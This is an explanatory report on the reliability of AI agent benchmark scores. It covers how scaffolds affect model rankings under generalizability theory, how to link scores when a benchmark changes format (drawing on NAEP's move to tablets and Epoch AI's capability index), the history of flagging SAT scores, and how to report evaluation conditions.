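Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, is a method for working out which test conditions make scores unreliable. In an essay exam, for example, students' scores may depend on which questions they get and who marks them. The method estimates how much each of these adds to the variance, a measure of how spread out scores are. An examiner can then predict whether adding questions or adding markers would make scores more reliable.

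Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the method to AI agents, with scaffolds in the role of markers. If every model attempts the same *t* tasks in the same *s* scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is:

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *MT*/*t* + *MS*/*s* + *R*/(*t* × *s*))

- ***M*** is the variance between models after averaging over tasks and scaffolds. It represents the differences that the ranking is meant to show.
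- ***MT*** is the variance from models being good at different tasks. A model that is strong on databases looks better if the test happens to include many database tasks. Adding tasks reduces this effect.
- ***MS*** is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better than others. Only adding scaffolds reduces it.
- ***R*** is the remaining variance, which includes luck in a single run and effects particular to one combination of model, task and scaffold. More tasks and more scaffolds both reduce it.

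The formula leaves out how hard the tasks are and how good the scaffolds are overall. If a better scaffold raises every model's ability estimate by the same amount, the models' order stays the same but their scores still change. A high reliability for the ranking is therefore not evidence of whether a model clears a fixed threshold.

Suppose *M* = 1, *MT* = 1, *MS* = 0.5 and *R* = 3.29. These variances are in squared log-odds, and 3.29 is the value that Hardy and colleagues' statistical model fixes for *R*. With 100 tasks and one scaffold:

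reliability = 1 / (1 + 1/100 + 0.5/1 + 3.29/100) = 1 / 1.543 ≈ 0.65

With 100 tasks and three scaffolds:

reliability = 1 / (1 + 1/100 + 0.5/3 + 3.29/300) = 1 / 1.188 ≈ 0.84

If the variances follow a bell curve, a reliability of 0.65 means the test puts two randomly chosen models in the right order about 80 percent of the time. At 0.84, the figure is about 87 percent.

With one scaffold and endless tasks, the terms for *MT* and *R* disappear, but *MS* stays at 0.5. The reliability is then 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, barely better than with 100 tasks. Spreading the same number of runs over several scaffolds helps far more:

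| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.84 |
| Endless | 1 | Endless | 0.67 |

In this example, 20 tasks in five scaffolds rank the models about as well as 100 tasks in three, with a third of the runs. But setting up a new scaffold takes work, and 20 tasks may cover too little of what a benchmark is supposed to test.

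Ranking whole systems is easier, because differences between scaffolds are part of what the test should measure. Suppose scaffold quality also has a variance of 0.5, and differences in which tasks each scaffold does well add a variance of 1. The variance between systems is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, and error comes only from the choice of tasks and luck. With 100 tasks, the reliability is 2 / (2 + 5.29/100), or about 0.97.

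### Reliability on real leaderboards

Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. Most came from Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which covers nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Few models had run in every scaffold, so the researchers used a Bayesian version of the method that can handle missing combinations.

On the nine HAL benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking whole systems, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the underlying models. At 0.148, the bell-curve calculation gives about a 63 percent chance of ordering two random models correctly, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

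Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks would match under two different scaffolds. The estimates, where 1 means complete agreement, ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce results from scientific papers.

Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by less than 0.1 on every HAL benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

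These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For example, the 95 percent interval for agreement on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. HAL also tends to pair a general scaffold with one built for the benchmark, and these may agree less than two good general scaffolds would. Reliability falls when the models are close in ability, however good the benchmark is, because *M* is then small.

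Using several benchmarks helps if the claim is about agents' abilities in general. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks per benchmark would reach 0.71 and cost about $8,000, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

They also checked their estimates of model ability against four outside benchmarks. The average Kendall's tau was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of HAL scores. This is encouraging, but three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models.

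### Do scaffolds matter more than models?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that when models are similarly capable, the scaffold often determines performance on long tasks more than the model does. Epoch AI likewise wrote in its review of SWE-bench Verified that the scaffold determines scores as much as the model's raw capabilities do.

The main experiment in the paper by Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold didn't retry failed commands or check the model's work. The improved one added retries and shortened the history, and the full one also added checks and could return to an earlier state after a mistake. The scores are averages of two runs:

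| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Score variance averaged 18.5 squared percentage points when the scaffold changed and 2.4 when the model changed, a ratio of 7.8. Under generalizability theory, this ratio is a poor guide to whether rankings will change, because about 16.7 of the 18.5 comes from better scaffolds raising the average of all three models. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 both gained 8.5 points between the minimal and full scaffolds, so GPT-5.4 stayed 3 points ahead.

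The other 1.8 comes from models responding differently to the scaffolds and from noise. GLM-5.1 gained 13 points and overtook GPT-5.4. Differences between the models' averages account for only 0.6, so one scaffold is a weak basis for ranking these three. Zhang, Xu and colleagues count six changes of order in nine comparisons, but three of them depend on a lead of half a point, or one success in 200 runs.

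The experiment's design also made a high ratio likely. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose the models for their nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and designed the scaffolds to differ substantially. If they had added a fourth model that scored 20 points below the others' average in every scaffold, the variance between models would have been about 77 and the variance between scaffolds about 18. They limit their claim to similarly capable models and don't present 7.8 as universal. Their leaderboard examples have a similar weakness, because most are cases where a new scaffold made a large difference.

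Upgrading the model within one scaffold has often produced larger gains than the 13.6-point median gap between scaffolds on Terminal-Bench. These examples come from Guo and colleagues:

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Older model | Newer model | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminus 2 | GPT-5: 35.2% | GPT-5.3-Codex: 64.7% | 29.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Codex CLI | GPT-5: 49.6% | GPT-5.5: 82.2% | 32.6 |
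| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 52.8% | Claude Opus 4.5: 76.8% | 24.0 |

Studies with a wider range of models also tend to find that the model matters more than the scaffold. In *MedicalHarness*, the scaffold and its fit with the model together explained about a quarter of the variance in scores. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. On Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark that Liu and Han describe, scores differed by up to 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model, and by up to 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold.

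Scaffolds therefore seem to matter most when models have similar scores, such as at the top of a leaderboard. They are unlikely to explain most of the progress between generations of models, but if a developer improves the scaffold along with the model, the scaffold could account for part of the gain.

### One scaffold, several, or each developer's best

**One locked scaffold.** The evaluator runs every model in the same scaffold. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety does this with Terminus 2, which gives models only a command line. This is the cheapest design, and it supports the claim that model A beats model B in that scaffold. To extend the claim to other scaffolds, the evaluator needs evidence that A beats B there too. The chosen scaffold may favour models trained in a similar one. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on records from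 one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another.

A crossed design runs every model in each of several scaffolds. This is the best basis for claiming that one model is better than another across scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest using at least two models and two scaffolds. The evaluator should choose scaffolds that people might really use, because a deliberately poor one could exaggerate the differences. The evaluator should also rerun some combinations of model and scaffold to measure noise.

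Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested whether each of four models followed banking rules in all five scaffolds. One model came first when a second copy of it reviewed its actions, and last when it had to search for the rules. Its scores differed by 11.5 points between scaffolds, while another model's differed by only 1.9. However, the test of whether scaffolds affected the models differently gave *p* = 0.07, so even 156 cases per combination of model and scaffold left some doubt.

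Testing each model with its developer's best scaffold suits claims about finished products but is a poor way to compare models, since one developer may have put more work into its scaffold. In October 2026, Morph, a software vendor, listed top scores on SWE-bench Pro of 61.5 percent in a standardised test and 89.9 percent among results that developers reported themselves. The two scores belong to different models, so the gap doesn't show how much the scaffolds contributed.

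A claim that a model is not dangerous also requires testing with the strongest scaffold available, which isn't always the developer's own product. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither product did better than METR's standard scaffolds for the two models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The evaluator may have to try several scaffolds and then rerun the best one. The rerun is needed because the highest of several scores is partly luck. If five scaffolds are equally good and each score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 1.7 points too high on average.

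An evaluator who has to replace a locked scaffold can check the change with a small crossed design, running several models in both the old and new scaffolds and repeating each run. The models should include the strongest one and some with close scores. If the gains differ between models by more than scores vary between reruns, the ranking may change. Even if all the models gain equally, the old scores and thresholds will be out of date.

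The test also needs enough tasks to detect a difference between scaffolds. Liu and Han estimate that an evaluator using 45 tasks would detect a 12-point difference between two scaffolds only about half the time, while an evaluator using 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

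## Linking scores from the old format to the new one

When a new format is harder than the old one but still measures the same skill, the simplest way to keep a continuous series of scores is to rerun every old model in the new format. This becomes impossible once developers withdraw some of the old models, and it may cost too much if there are hundreds. The evaluator then needs a link, a rule for converting scores from one format to the scale of the other.

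### Prediction, scale alignment and equating

Suppose ten models take a benchmark in both formats. These anchor models average 60 in the old format and 52 in the new one, with standard deviations of 10 and 12. Another model takes only the new format and scores 64. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) explains that the right way to convert such a score depends on what the converted score is for.

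Scale alignment gives converted scores the same average and spread as scores in the old format. The simplest version is linear:

converted score = 60 + (10/12) × (64 − 52) = 70

The model scored one standard deviation above the anchor models' average in the new format, and 70 is one standard deviation above their average in the old one.

Prediction estimates what this particular model would have scored in the old format. It uses the same formula but also multiplies by the correlation between the two formats. With a correlation of 0.8:

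predicted score = 60 + 0.8 × (10/12) × (64 − 52) = 68

The prediction is closer to the average because a model with an unusually high score in one format tends to have a less unusual score in the other. Predictions also can't be reversed. A model that scored 68 in the old format has a predicted score of about 60 in the new one, not 64, whereas scale alignment converts 70 back to exactly 64.

Prediction has the smallest average error for a question about one model, such as whether it would have passed an old threshold. It suits a continuous series less well because predicted scores cluster around the average, so a leading model could seem to get worse merely because the format changed.

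Equating can use the same formula as scale alignment, but the tests must meet much stricter requirements because people will treat the converted scores as interchangeable with the old ones. DePascale and Gong list five requirements that Holland and Dorans set out in 2006. This report adds the AI examples.

| Requirement | Meaning | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal construct | Both versions measure the same skill | An arithmetic test gains a code interpreter |
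| Equal reliability | Both versions are equally precise | The old score averages five runs of 200 questions, and the new one comes from a single run of 50 |
| Symmetry | Converting a score and converting it back returns the original | The evaluator converts scores by prediction |
| Equity | Test takers have no reason to prefer either version | Written answers replace four-option multiple choice, so very weak models lose the 25 percent they got by guessing, and a conversion fitted to stronger models doesn't restore it |
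| Population invariance | The conversion is the same whichever group of test takers it comes from | Questions become images, and one developer's models lose far more points than another's |

Moses adds that both versions must have the same conditions, including instructions, layout, timing and aids. A format change breaks this requirement by definition. Linking scores across a format change is therefore scale alignment, and the converted scores are more accurately called "linked" than "equated". Moses also says that real tests are unlikely to meet the requirements perfectly. The requirements are still a useful checklist, because each failure rules out some uses of the converted scores. For example, unequal precision may do little harm to an average over many models, but it matters for one model close to a pass mark.

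### Anchor models and anchor questions

Unlike students, models that keep no memory between runs can easily take both versions of a test. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses this to put all of a benchmark's questions on one scale by having every model answer every question, which is rarely feasible with people.

Linking is difficult because few models have scores on both formats. With ten anchor models and a correlation of 0.8, the 95 percent interval for the converted score of 70 runs from about 65 to 75, and that assumes the models are independent. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) had only six systems with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In one of the links it examined, leaving out one system at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. The paper recommends choosing anchors deliberately, from several model families and across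 the full range of old scores.

Evaluators can't run the new format on a withdrawn model. The anchors that remain are mostly recent models, so evaluators have to assume that the new format would have affected older models in the same way. This assumption is doubtful if newer models had much more training on images or tools. Models with downloadable weights make good permanent anchors because anyone with a copy can keep running them. For other models, evaluators should run the new format before the developer withdraws them.

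If no old models are left, anchor questions can connect the formats, provided that someone saved the old models' answers. The new models have to answer the anchor questions in the old format. Otherwise the format change affects the anchors too. Suppose the two groups have these results:

| | Anchor questions: average (SD) | Full test: average (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Old models, old format | 55 (10) | 48 (8) |
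| New models, new format | 70 (10) | 60 (12) |

A new model scores 66 on the full test. The evaluator converts this in two steps:

1. Among the new models, 66 is half a standard deviation above average, which corresponds to 75 on the anchor questions.
2. Among the old models, 75 on the anchor questions is two standard deviations above average, which corresponds to 64 on the old test.

This conversion is fragile because few old models, if any, scored as high as 75 on the anchor questions, so the second step assumes that the pattern among weaker models continues above their range. Also, if the anchor questions leaked into the new models' training data, their anchor scores will overstate their ability, and all their converted scores will be too high.

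### Checking whether one conversion fits every model family

Suppose five of the ten anchor models come from family A and five from family B. Family A averages 62 in the old format and 50 in the new one, while family B averages 58 and 54. Together they still average 60 and 52. If the evaluator keeps the slope of 10/12 but links each family separately, a score of 64 converts to three different values:

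| Anchor models used | Calculation | Converted score |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 60 + (10/12) × (64 − 52) | 70.0 |
| Family A | 62 + (10/12) × (64 − 50) | 73.7 |
| Family B | 58 + (10/12) × (64 − 54) | 66.3 |

The single conversion is about 4 points too low for family A and 4 points too high for family B. It can also put models in the wrong order. If a family A model scores 64 and a family B model scores 66, the single conversion gives 70.0 and 71.7, which puts the family B model ahead. The separate conversions give 73.7 and 68.0, which puts the family A model ahead by 5.7 points.

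*Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) introduced measures of how far such group conversions differ. In this example, the typical difference from the overall conversion is 3.7 points, or 0.37 standard deviations. An evaluator with an equivalence margin of 3 points should reject the single conversion if the difference is real. With five models per family and a correlation of 0.8, a difference of this size would be borderline evidence, so the evaluator should test more models before deciding.

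If each family had its own conversion, a new developer's models would have none, and two models with identical answers would get different scores because of who made them. It is better to find out why one family loses more when the format changes. If its models misread the images, for instance, clearer images might make a single conversion work.

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) compares MMLU results for 22 models across two public collections. One collection recorded the probability that a model assigned to the correct option, and the other recorded whether its written answer was correct. Models generally seemed more able in the second. When Takayama and Shimizu rescored the first collection by taking each model's most probable option as its answer, average accuracy came much closer to that in the second, so the scoring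 rule probably explains much of the gap. The remaining differences varied in size and even direction between models and subjects, so no single conversion could have removed them.

### How NAEP kept its trend when it moved to tablets

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs NAEP, assumed from the start that the move to tablets in 2017 would change scores. NCES (2018) describes how it gave the paper test to a random share of students in the same schools. For each subject and grade, about 40,000 students took the test on paper and 150,000 on tablets. NAEP's account of the mathematics test describes a link in two steps:

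1. The 2017 paper test shared most of its questions with the 2015 paper test, so NCES used those questions to link the two years.
2. Random assignment made the paper and tablet groups equally able on average. NCES could therefore attribute the difference between their scores to the format, and it aligned the tablet scores with the paper scores.

The anchor questions were on paper in both years, and the format changed only in the second step, which compared equivalent groups, so neither step mixed a change in students with a change in format.

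The paper version was easier in every case, and the average share of correct answers was higher by 5.3 percentage points in fourth-grade reading, 3.7 in fourth-grade mathematics, 2.9 in eighth-grade mathematics and 1.9 in eighth-grade reading.

The second step of the link forces the national averages for paper and tablets to match, so the real test was whether the national link also fitted particular groups and states. Among national groups, NCES found one significant difference, for fourth-graders with disabilities in mathematics. Of 208 comparisons covering 52 states and other jurisdictions, 21 showed significant differences, and only two still did after a correction for the number of comparisons. NCES decided to keep trend lines that went back more than 25 years.

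Some people were less sure about the state results. Louisiana's superintendent, John White, raised this concern in *Letter to Dr. Peggy Carr* (2018) and asked for separate paper and tablet results. *The 2017 NAEP Results* (2018) called for NCES to publish the full data and argued that the usual comparisons between states and with earlier years were not straightforward.

The figures partly support the critics. At the usual 5 percent level, chance would produce about 10 significant results out of 208, so the 21 found suggest that the link fitted a few states poorly. Each state also had only about 500 students take the test on paper, too few to detect small differences. Louisiana's fourth-graders averaged 211 in reading on tablets and an estimated 214 on paper, and even that three-point gap was not significant. In eight of the 21 significant cases, the state's trend would have looked different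 on paper, and in seven of those eight the trend was more favourable on tablets. The evidence for the national trend is strong, but a change of two or three points in one state could come from the link.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Evaluators can also link many tests at once. Epoch AI does this to compare models that never took the same benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which treats whole benchmarks much as item response theory treats questions. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

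expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

The slope corresponds to a question's discrimination. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should therefore score 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

Models tested on several benchmarks link the scores from those benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations, and left out models with three scores or fewer. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model now needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near 0 or 100 percent give little information about its capability. The index now also includes 90 percent intervals.

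Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between values are meaningful. It estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, and there is good evidence that this is roughly true. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was nearly as high for benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as for those from the same category (0.79).

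But the index has the same problem as the link between families A and B. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses "Claudiness" for the main pattern left after accounting for general capability, which is strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics. Using the index to convert coding scores into vision scores would therefore overrate many Claude models. Because the index is a scale alignment across different constructs, it is much better suited to showing broad trends than to filling in one model's missing score.

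Differences in how tests are run can also affect the index. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself under consistent settings, but takes other scores from outside sources that may use different scaffolds for different models. Some of the index's rise may therefore come from better scaffolds. Epoch AI reports that its own score for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond averaged 55 percent, compared with a published 65 percent, and it attributes the gap to different settings.

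An evaluator could use the same method for a single benchmark that changes format, by entering the two formats as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope. Models tested on both formats would link them. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two roughly doubles its weight, so the evaluator would have to reduce the weight of each format to compensate.

The method also needs plenty of overlap. According to a third-party summary page, *Epoch AI*, Anthropic built an internal version of the index with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Too few results connect these benchmarks to the public data, so Anthropic's index values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

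### When to start a new series

NAEP's writing test shows how a link can fail despite careful planning. Eighth-graders wrote on laptops in 2011 and on tablets in 2017, so NCES also tested some students on laptops in 2017. According to NCES's *2017 Writing*, students in the main tablet test did worse than laptop users in either year. NCES couldn't tell whether the device alone caused the gap or whether students' writing skills also differed, and it concluded that it needed to investigate further. NAEP had broken its writing trend before, and a former NCES commissioner told Education Week that students' performance in digital writing had differed enough to warrant a new trend line.

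No published standard says when an AI evaluator should give up on a link, but the requirements and cases above suggest starting a new series if any of these is true:

- **The new format changes the construct.** Converted scores would describe a skill that the new test didn't measure.
- **Nothing separates the format from the test takers.** If old models took only the old format, new models took only the new one and there are no anchor questions, a rise in scores could come from either.
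- **Model families need different conversions.** The difference matters if it exceeds the equivalence margin and the evaluator can't remove its cause.
- **Scores in one format are near the floor or ceiling.** If five models all score 98 percent in the old format, no conversion can recover the differences between them.
- **The link is too imprecise for the claim.** Errors also add up over repeated changes. If each link has an independent standard error of 2 points, a chain of four has a standard error of 4.

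Evaluators should be especially careful when comparing converted scores with a danger threshold. If the conversion makes one model family's scores 4 points too low, a dangerous model from that family could fall below the threshold. Evaluators should run the model in the format used to set the threshold, or ask the people who set it to choose a new one for the new format.

An evaluator who starts a new series can keep the old one. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, keeps withdrawn models on its leaderboard, with their scores frozen and labelled with the version that produced them. The evaluator should still run as many models as possible in both formats during the changeover, so that the data will exist if a link later turns out to be feasible.

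### Rechecking a link

A link reflects the models and software that the evaluator used to calculate it, so it can go out of date as quickly as a correction for the PARCC exam's online penalty would have. Whenever a new model family appears, the evaluator should run at least a few of its models in both formats and compare their actual old-format scores with the converted ones. If most of the converted scores are wrong in the same direction, the link is out of date.

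The grader can change as well. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested language models that mark essays and found that upgrading a model to a new version could shift scores by up to 13 percent of the scale. Another version became unavailable during the study. Marking the same 20 essays again with each new version caught four of the five shifts. An evaluator whose benchmark uses a model as its grader can save a set of answers and have each new version mark them. If the marks change, the evaluator has to recalculate the link before combining old and new scores.

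Updating a link can also change results that people have already used. Epoch AI recalculates its whole index when new data arrives, so a model's value may shift slightly even if nobody has retested the model. Recalculating makes the best use of the data, but a threshold based on last year's values may no longer mean the same thing. An evaluator who needs stable values can freeze the conversion and replace it only when a check fails.

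NAEP runs a new check even for small changes. In 2024 it began to replace its Surface Pro tablets with Chromebooks. Donoghue and Xu, in *2024 NAEP Digital Device Bridge Study for Mathematics and Reading*, describe how NAEP randomly assigned twelfth-graders to one of the two devices. Average scores on the questions differed by 0.1 percentage points in mathematics and 0.2 in reading, and no student group showed a significant difference. NAEP combined the two samples and continued the trend. It had kept just over half the students on the old device so that it could continue the trend from their scores alone if the link failed. An AI evaluator can get the same protection by continuing to run the old format until the new one has passed its checks.

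## Reporting scores obtained under different conditions

Until 2003, SAT scores earned with extra time were marked with an asterisk so that admissions officers would know the test had been taken under "nonstandard" conditions (Los Angeles Times, *Extra Time Given for SAT Testing Will No Longer Be Noted*). The ACT marked such scores "special". This practice is called flagging, and people disputed whether those who use a score need to know how the test was given.

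### Why testing companies flagged scores

The 1999 edition of the Standards supported flagging scores from modified tests in some cases. As Gregg, Mather and colleagues (2002) quote it in *The Flagging Test Scores of Individuals with Disabilities*, test makers should not flag a score when credible evidence shows that regular and modified scores are comparable. Without such evidence, they should describe the modification, if the law allows. There was reason to doubt that SAT scores were comparable, because Willingham and colleagues had found that scores earned with extra time tended to predict higher college grades than students got.

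Mark Breimhorst and two disability groups sued Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the SAT for the College Board. They argued that flagging scores earned with extra time violated the Americans with Disabilities Act and other laws. ETS denied this. The judge called the flag a "scarlet letter", according to *Breimhorst v. ETS*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Disability Rights Advocates. In December 2000, ETS agreed to stop flagging scores on several tests and to let an expert panel consider flagging on the SAT.

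Gregg and colleagues wrote the report of the panel's majority, which wanted the flags to end for three main reasons:

- **Speed.** The College Board said the SAT did not measure speed, so a time limit that held back slow readers made their scores less accurate. Students with disabilities who retook the test with extra time gained 45 points on the verbal section and 38 in mathematics. Other students, who retook it in standard time, gained 13 and 12.
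- **Prediction.** SAT scores overpredicted the grades of men with learning disabilities by 0.21 on a standardised scale, and those of women by only 0.02. The figure for African-American men was 0.22, and nobody flagged their scores.
- **Harm.** A flag revealed that a student had a disability, which discouraged students from asking for time they needed. Colleges also admitted fewer students with flagged scores than expected.

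The argument about harm is the strongest. The retest gains don't show who benefits more from extra time, because the students without disabilities got no extra time. The majority called the evidence on comparability mixed. Under the 1999 Standards, mixed evidence would normally be a reason to give readers more information. The majority instead wanted strong evidence that the scores were not comparable before it would accept a flag. That requirement is reasonable if flags hurt people, but it rests more on a judgement about fairness than on a finding about measurement.

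### How the flags ended

| Test | When flagging ended | How |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | October 1, 2003 | Settlement of July 2002 |
| ACT | Tests taken from September 27, 2003 | ACT's own decision |
| LSAT | 2014 | Consent decree |

The College Board's *Settlement Agreement and Full and Final Release of Claims* (2002) removed flags for extra time from all score reports issued from October 2003 on, even for tests taken earlier. But it left open claims about flags "due to changes in construct", so it didn't settle how to report scores from what the Standards now call a modification.

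ACT decided to stop flagging disabled students' scores 11 days after the College Board settled, according to Education Week's *Special Education* (2002). The EDU Ledger's *SAT, ACT to Stop Flagging Disabled Students' Test Scores* gives the starting date. For the LSAT, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Consent Decree* permanently banned flagging scores earned with extra time and required score reports to give the same information for every candidate.

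Neither the College Board nor the Law School Admission Council admitted breaking the law, and no court decided whether either had. ILRU's *Public Accommodations Examinations and Courses* describes a 1999 decision in which an appeals court refused to order a flag removed from a medical student's scores. The U.S. Department of Justice's *ADA Requirements* now advises that the ADA prohibits flagging policies that keep people with disabilities from competing fairly.

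### Marking a person and documenting a test

The Justice Department objects to flagging scores earned with disability accommodations because a flag reveals the disability, suggests that the score is undeserved and discourages people from using their rights. An AI model has no medical privacy to protect, and fear of discrimination won't stop it from asking for a larger token budget. Its developer may dislike a note that the model used ten times as many tokens as a rival, but buyers and regulators need that information.

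The objection still applies to human participants whose benchmark scores are used as a baseline. An evaluator can report that 12 of 100 participants had extra time without identifying them.

The SAT's asterisk was also poor documentation, because it didn't tell readers what had changed or how much difference the change made. AI evaluators can avoid both problems by giving the full conditions for every score. If they mark only the exceptions, readers may assume that the original conditions were the right ones.

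### What NIST's draft asks evaluators to report

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations and reporting results.

The International Network's guidance lists the draft among the sources that cover scaffold design in more depth. Researchers at Princeton University discuss several of the draft's practices in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026):

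- **Settings.** Evaluators should document how they ran the test, including how many times the model tried each question.
- **Results.** They should consider publishing results for each question as well as the average. The draft describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.
- **Uncertainty.** They should remember that prompt format and the test environment can affect scores in ways that their statistics don't cover.
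- **Claims.** They should state the limits of what the results show.

After a format change, results for each question also let readers check the size and uncertainty of its effect for themselves.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. An agent that scores 70 percent may always fail the same tasks, or it may fail different ones each time. Its developer can work on a fixed set of failures, but unpredictable failures are harder to guard against.

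Evaluators also need to say which kind of accuracy their margin of error applies to. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on all questions of the same kind. The second is more uncertain, so two models may differ clearly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider set.

Comments on AI 800-2 closed on March 31, 2026, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (November 2026) announces a draft on a different subject. Evaluators can already use AI 800-2 but should cite it as a draft.

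### Disclosing the scaffold

Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who argue that scaffolds often matter more than models on long tasks, propose that every agent benchmark result come with a "Harness Card". It has seven parts:

| Part | What the evaluator discloses |
|---|---|
| Execution | Software environment, isolation from other systems, and limits on steps and tasks |
| Tools | Available tools, their input formats and how they report errors |
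| Context | Maximum context length, memory, and rules for shortening or retrieving text |
| Scheduling | How the agent's loop works and when it retries |
| Observability | What the scaffold logs |
| Verification | Checks on the agent's work |
| Governance | Permissions and points where a person must approve an action |

If two cards show that one scaffold has more tools, a higher step limit and a different retry rule, readers still can't tell how much each difference changed the score. Finding that out requires an experiment that runs several models in several scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in hoping that readers could compare two cards and tell whether a difference in scores came from the models, the scaffolds or how well they fit together.

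Their paper doesn't directly address three practical objections.

Filling in a card takes little work, and software could copy most of the entries from the scaffold's settings. Experiments take more, because testing two models on 100 tasks requires 200 runs in one scaffold and 400 in two. It therefore makes sense to require a card for every result, but an experiment only when someone claims that one model beats another across scaffolds.

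Companies compete partly on their scaffolds, so they may not want to publish their prompts or code. They can still disclose budgets, tools, retry rules and stopping conditions, and show the rest to an outside evaluator in confidence. If a company won't do this, its score can support a claim about the finished product, but not a ranking of the underlying models.

A card only has to describe the run that produced the score, even if the scaffold changes every week and the card may soon no longer match the current product. The evaluator should record the version and dates, save a copy of the software if possible, and check that a hosted product didn't change during the test.

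### A short reporting form

Evaluators can summarise the effect of a format change in five lines: the claim, the conditions that differed, the evidence, the size and uncertainty of the effect, and a verdict. This form doesn't come from a published standard. It has four possible verdicts:

- **Interchangeable.** Either score can replace the other for every intended purpose. This will be rare, though NAEP's switch to Chromebooks came close.
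- **Comparable for a named claim.** Both scores support the same conclusion, but they may not do so for other claims.
- **Comparable after linking.** The scores support the claim only after a conversion, which the evaluator publishes along with its margin of error.
- **Not comparable.** The change altered the construct, the evidence contradicts the claim, or there is too little evidence. The evaluator should say which.

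As in the 1999 Standards, treating scores obtained under different conditions as comparable requires evidence that they are. There is little reason to reverse that rule for AI, since a note about test conditions doesn't stigmatise a model.

Suppose an evaluator moves a benchmark of 1,000 chemistry questions from text to images. Before the test, the evaluator sets a limit of 5 points on how much the new format may change model A's lead over model B.

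| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model A knows more chemistry than model B. |
| Conditions that differed | Images replaced typed text. The instructions, token budget, scoring and single attempt stayed the same, and neither model had tools. |
| Evidence | Both models answered every question in both formats. From their own transcriptions of the images, A scored 79 percent and B scored 69. |
| Size and uncertainty | A fell from 80 to 76 percent and B from 70 to 65. A's lead grew by 1 point, with a 90 percent interval from −1.4 to 3.4. |
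| Verdict | Comparable for the claim that A knows more chemistry than B. |

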